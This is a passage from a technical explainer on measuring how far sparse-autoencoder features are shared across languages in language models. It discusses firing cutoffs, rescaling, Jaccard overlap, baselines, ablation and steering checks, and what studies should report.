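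For this reason, a sweep over many cutoffs is more useful as a curve than as a way to find a better cutoff. The researcher plots the overlap for translations and for unrelated texts at each cutoff. As with the missed Serbian features, a rise in the translation curve as the cutoff falls points to weak firing only if the curve for unrelated texts stays low. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs a small check of this kind on a new type of dictionary, recalculating its overlaps with three definitions of firing (nonzero, positive and negative activations). Sweeping below the threshold of a JumpReLU dictionary takes some extra work because the standard output there is always zero.

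Rescaling by language changes the cutoff for only one language. Dividing the second language's activations by 0.7 has the same effect as lowering its cutoff to 0.7 and leaving English at 1.0. This admits extra noise only in the second language, where the features may already be less reliable.

The researcher also has to estimate the factor. The three features that pass the threshold in both languages give a ratio of about 0.7. The totals give 7.8/9.0, or 0.87, because the word-assembly feature partly offsets the weakness of the others. Dividing by 0.87 recovers only one of the two missed concepts and gives an index of 0.67. But using only features that fire in both languages leaves out the ones that weakened most.

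A more serious objection is that rescaling can hide a real deficit. Harrasse and colleagues found with Arabic that a feature can be present but too weak to produce the right answer. After rescaling, such a feature counts as fully shared, although the model's later layers still receive the weak activation.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in a dictionary shared by four language models whose activations differ in scale. They normalise the activations only to select the active features and keep the original magnitudes for everything else. A study of languages could likewise choose active sets after rescaling and report the original activations next to the overlap, which would keep the deficit visible.

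The same team's comparison of SharedSAE with an older method, SPARC, shows why features should be selected separately for each model or language. SPARC can select one set of features for all models at once. With this joint selection, its feature magnitudes were more strongly correlated across models than SharedSAE's, but when each model selected its features separately, SharedSAE's correlations were stronger. Joint selection had therefore created part of the agreement between models. Adding the English and Serbian scores together and picking a single active set from the total would be the equivalent mistake in a language study.

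Making the sets the same size removes the ceiling that unequal sizes place on the index, and it also cancels the effect of uniformly weaker activations. But in the example, the word-assembly feature takes one of the four places, so the index reaches only 0.60. The index also varies with the number of places, from 0.50 with three to 0.67 with five.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used feature lists of equal length to study slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. Their sentences contain words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire". For each of the 131,072 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT, they subtracted the firing rate on literal uses from the rate on slang uses, and they kept the 100 features with the largest difference in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. Equal lists prevent a language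 with more firing features from dominating the comparison. However, each list has 100 features even if fewer than 100 respond to slang in that language.

Matched lists don't remove the effects of tokenization either. At layer 9, Hebrew and Russian shared 15 features that were not on the English list, while Hebrew and English shared only six that were not on the Russian list. Kialy and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the lower-resource status of Hebrew and Russian. Another possible reason is that the Hebrew and Russian target words average nearly 1.9 tokens each, compared with about 1.0 in English, and firing rates are calculated per token. A feature that fires only once the word is complete would have its rate roughly halved in Hebrew and Russian but not in English, so other kinds of features would be more likely to make the Hebrew and Russian lists.

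Parallel text ensures that a feature isn't missing simply because the two texts are about different things, but it doesn't correct for weak activations or extra tokens. Its main limitation is that good translations are scarcest for the languages with the least text. Translated sentences may also keep some of the structure of the original, which could make languages look more alike than they do in ordinary use. To study one specific property, such as grammatical gender, researchers can use text labeled for that property instead of translations.

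### When subtracting a baseline is not enough

Even a precise overlap value can be impossible to interpret without a baseline. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) measures how often features in Mamba and Pythia, two language models with different designs, fire in the same places. The best match for each of 12,288 Mamba features had an index between 0.234 and 0.411. The paper sorts the features into categories, labelling those below 0.25 "alien", but describes these categories as only descriptive because nobody has established a baseline. It proposes using random pairs of features as the baseline. Each published value is the best of many matches, so a fair baseline would also need to take the best of many random matches.

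A baseline should also match how often features fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* calls a feature novel if its best match in an ordinary dictionary has an index below 0.1. Random sets with equally low firing rates often score below 0.1 too, so some of the apparent novelty comes from rarity. A comparison of languages could have the same problem if one language's features are more specialised and fire less often.

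Karne's random partners, matched for language, script and length, are a good model for a baseline when measuring overlap between texts. A baseline from English texts alone would miss any features that fire in nearly all Russian sentences, and shorter partners would have fewer chances to activate a feature under the "anywhere" rule.

Kialy and colleagues built their baseline by shuffling the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and recalculating the lists. This preserves each feature's overall firing rate and removes only its association with slang. The shuffled lists had an average of 0.74 features in common across all three languages, and never more than seven, compared with the nine and ten found with the real labels. Three lists drawn at random from the whole dictionary would share about 0.00006 features on average. The shuffled baseline is more than 10,000 times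 higher, so assuming that every feature is equally likely to be listed can greatly underestimate the overlap expected by chance.

Most studies either subtract a baseline from the overlap or compare the two side by side. This is enough to show that translations share more features than unrelated texts do, but not to rank languages, because the Jaccard index doesn't rise linearly with the number of shared features.

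Suppose every active set has 20 features. Some are generic and fire on all texts, and the rest depend on the content. In both language pairs below, translations share exactly half of their content features, and unrelated texts share none.

| | Generic features | Content features | Index for unrelated texts | Index for translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language pair | 4 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
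| Second language pair | 12 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The raw index makes the second pair look more shared, and the difference from the baseline makes it look less shared. Neither is right. The solution is to go back to the number of shared features, which is

$$x = \frac{J(a+b)}{1+J}$$

If $x_0$ is the number shared by unrelated texts and both sets have $n$ features, the share of the remaining features that translations have in common is

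$$\frac{x - x_0}{n - x_0}$$

This gives 0.5 for both pairs, from (12 − 4)/(20 − 4) for the first and (16 − 12)/(20 − 12) for the second. For Karne's English–Russian comparison, with two sets of 22, it gives about 0.43. That figure is approximate because the published overlaps are averages over all layers, while the set size comes from a single layer. The formula assumes that the generic features also fire on both translations, which seems reasonable but is worth checking.

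Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for unequal set sizes. Suppose one language pair has sets of 20 and 30 active features, and another has two sets of 25. If translations share 18 features in each pair and unrelated texts share five, both pairs have a Jaccard index of 0.56 and a baseline of 0.11, so subtraction gives 0.45 for both. But in the first pair, 18 of the 20 features in the smaller set are shared, and the index is close to 0.67, the highest value those set sizes allow. In the second pair, the index could reach 1, but each language has seven features that the other lacks.

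Dividing by the ceiling could correct for this, but it has the same drawback as rescaling. If the smaller set has only 20 features because ten English ones failed to fire, dividing by the ceiling removes the effect of those failures from the index, even though the study was meant to detect them.

A baseline also can't correct for weak firing. The earlier calculation from Karne's margins showed that weak firing shrinks the gap between translations and unrelated texts.

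### Checks that do not depend on counts

Researchers can also remove the shared features and see what stops working. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) did this for grammar in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

For each language and grammatical property, such as gender, number or tense, the team trained a simple classifier to detect the property from the model's internal states at layer 16. They then estimated how much each sparse feature influenced the classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential. Lists for the same property in different languages had an intersection over union of up to 50%, which for two languages means they shared about 21 of 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in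 all 15 languages that mark gender. The team had no baseline from unrelated texts, but the multilingual features for different properties overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so most are fairly specific to their property.

The researchers then removed every feature on the lists of at least two languages. The classifiers' average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. When they removed only the most multilingual quarter of these features, accuracy still fell to 64%. The classifiers depended much less on features influential in just one language.

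The removal test suggests that a fairly small group of shared features carries most of the information the classifiers use. Features outside that group lower the overlap without contributing much, so an overlap of 50% or less does not necessarily mean that half of a language's grammar is separate from that of other languages.

These findings have limits. The team ranked features partly by the strength of their effect, so the top quarter contains the most influential features as well as the most widely shared ones. The classifiers detect information in the model's internal state, but the model may not use all of it. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the model's own writing. In a separate translation test, they could often switch the tense, number or gender of the output by changing a single shared feature, but for some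 properties one feature was not enough. All 23 languages were in Aya's training data, so the study provides no evidence about languages with almost no text.

To test their shared features, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten features from layer 20 and added the result to the model at various strengths as it generated text. GPT-4o-mini scored how formal the text was. Formality fell as the strength increased in all nine languages tested, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. Six of these languages, including Amharic and Georgian, were not used to choose the features. Adding random features did not have the same effect.

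Only ten of the 250 different features on the three lists at layer 20 appeared on all three. Those ten had a similar effect across nine languages, although a count would suggest very little sharing. The scores for Amharic and Georgian are less certain, because the team compared the automatic scores with human ratings in only four other languages, where the correlation was a moderate 0.62. The experiment shows that the model responds to these directions when someone adds them, but it doesn't show that the features fire on ordinary Amharic slang.

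Andrylie and colleagues ran a similar check on the features that SAE-LAPE found in all 15 of their languages. Suppressing those features made Llama 3.2 1B worse at predicting text by about the same amount in each language, which confirms that the features matter in all of them. But their method selects features that fire very often and at similar rates in every language, so we would expect an even effect, and it doesn't show that the languages share rarer concepts.

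Ognev and colleagues calculate, for each feature, the correlation between its activations in two models on the same pieces of text. The same method could compare a feature's activations on the same texts in two languages. A feature that always fired at 70% of its English level in the other language would have a correlation of 1, without rescaling. A feature that fired on unrelated sentences in the two languages would have a correlation near zero, even if it passed the cutoff equally often in both. The researcher would have to use scores from before the cutoff to avoid losing weak responses.

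Another useful check is whether the dictionary works equally well in each language. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's internal states with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On their scale, 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original state, and 0 means it works no better than setting the state to zero.

| Language | Share of predictive ability recovered |
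|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

This dictionary, trained mainly on English text, loses about 19% of the model's predictive ability in Chinese, compared with 7% in English, even though Chinese has plenty of text. A low overlap between English and Chinese could therefore come partly from the dictionary. The loss in Indonesian is nearly as low as in English, so a language outside the top few by amount of text isn't always at a disadvantage with this dictionary.

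### What a study should report

Readers can interpret an overlap figure only if they know how researchers produced it and how large the active set was in each language. Researchers already have most of this information.

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Text | Source, length, and who translated and checked it |
| Tokens | Tokenizer, and average tokens per sentence in each language |
| Dictionary | Training text, width, and share of predictive ability recovered in each language |
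| Firing cutoff | Type and value, and the average L0 in each language |
| Aggregation rule | Which tokens count, and whether pooling comes before or after the dictionary |
| Active sets | Average size in each language, at each layer |
| Overlap | Jaccard index at each layer, the share of each set that the other recovers, and a margin of error |
| Baseline | Overlap of unrelated texts in the same two languages, with matching lengths |
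| Sensitivity | Overlap and baseline at several cutoffs, including some below the main one |

Studies that count how often features fire over a corpus should also report the frequency cutoff and its denominator (tokens, texts or windows). It is useful to include the overlap between a text and its paraphrase in the same language, which shows how high overlap can realistically go. Studies that rescale activations or match set sizes should report the uncorrected figure too.

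A complete result for the six features in the example would cover both cutoffs. At a cutoff of 1.0, five features are active in English and four in the other language. Three are active in both, which is 60% of the English set and 75% of the other set, and the Jaccard index is 0.50. At a cutoff of 0.7, the index is 0.83, and the only unshared feature is one that assembles words.
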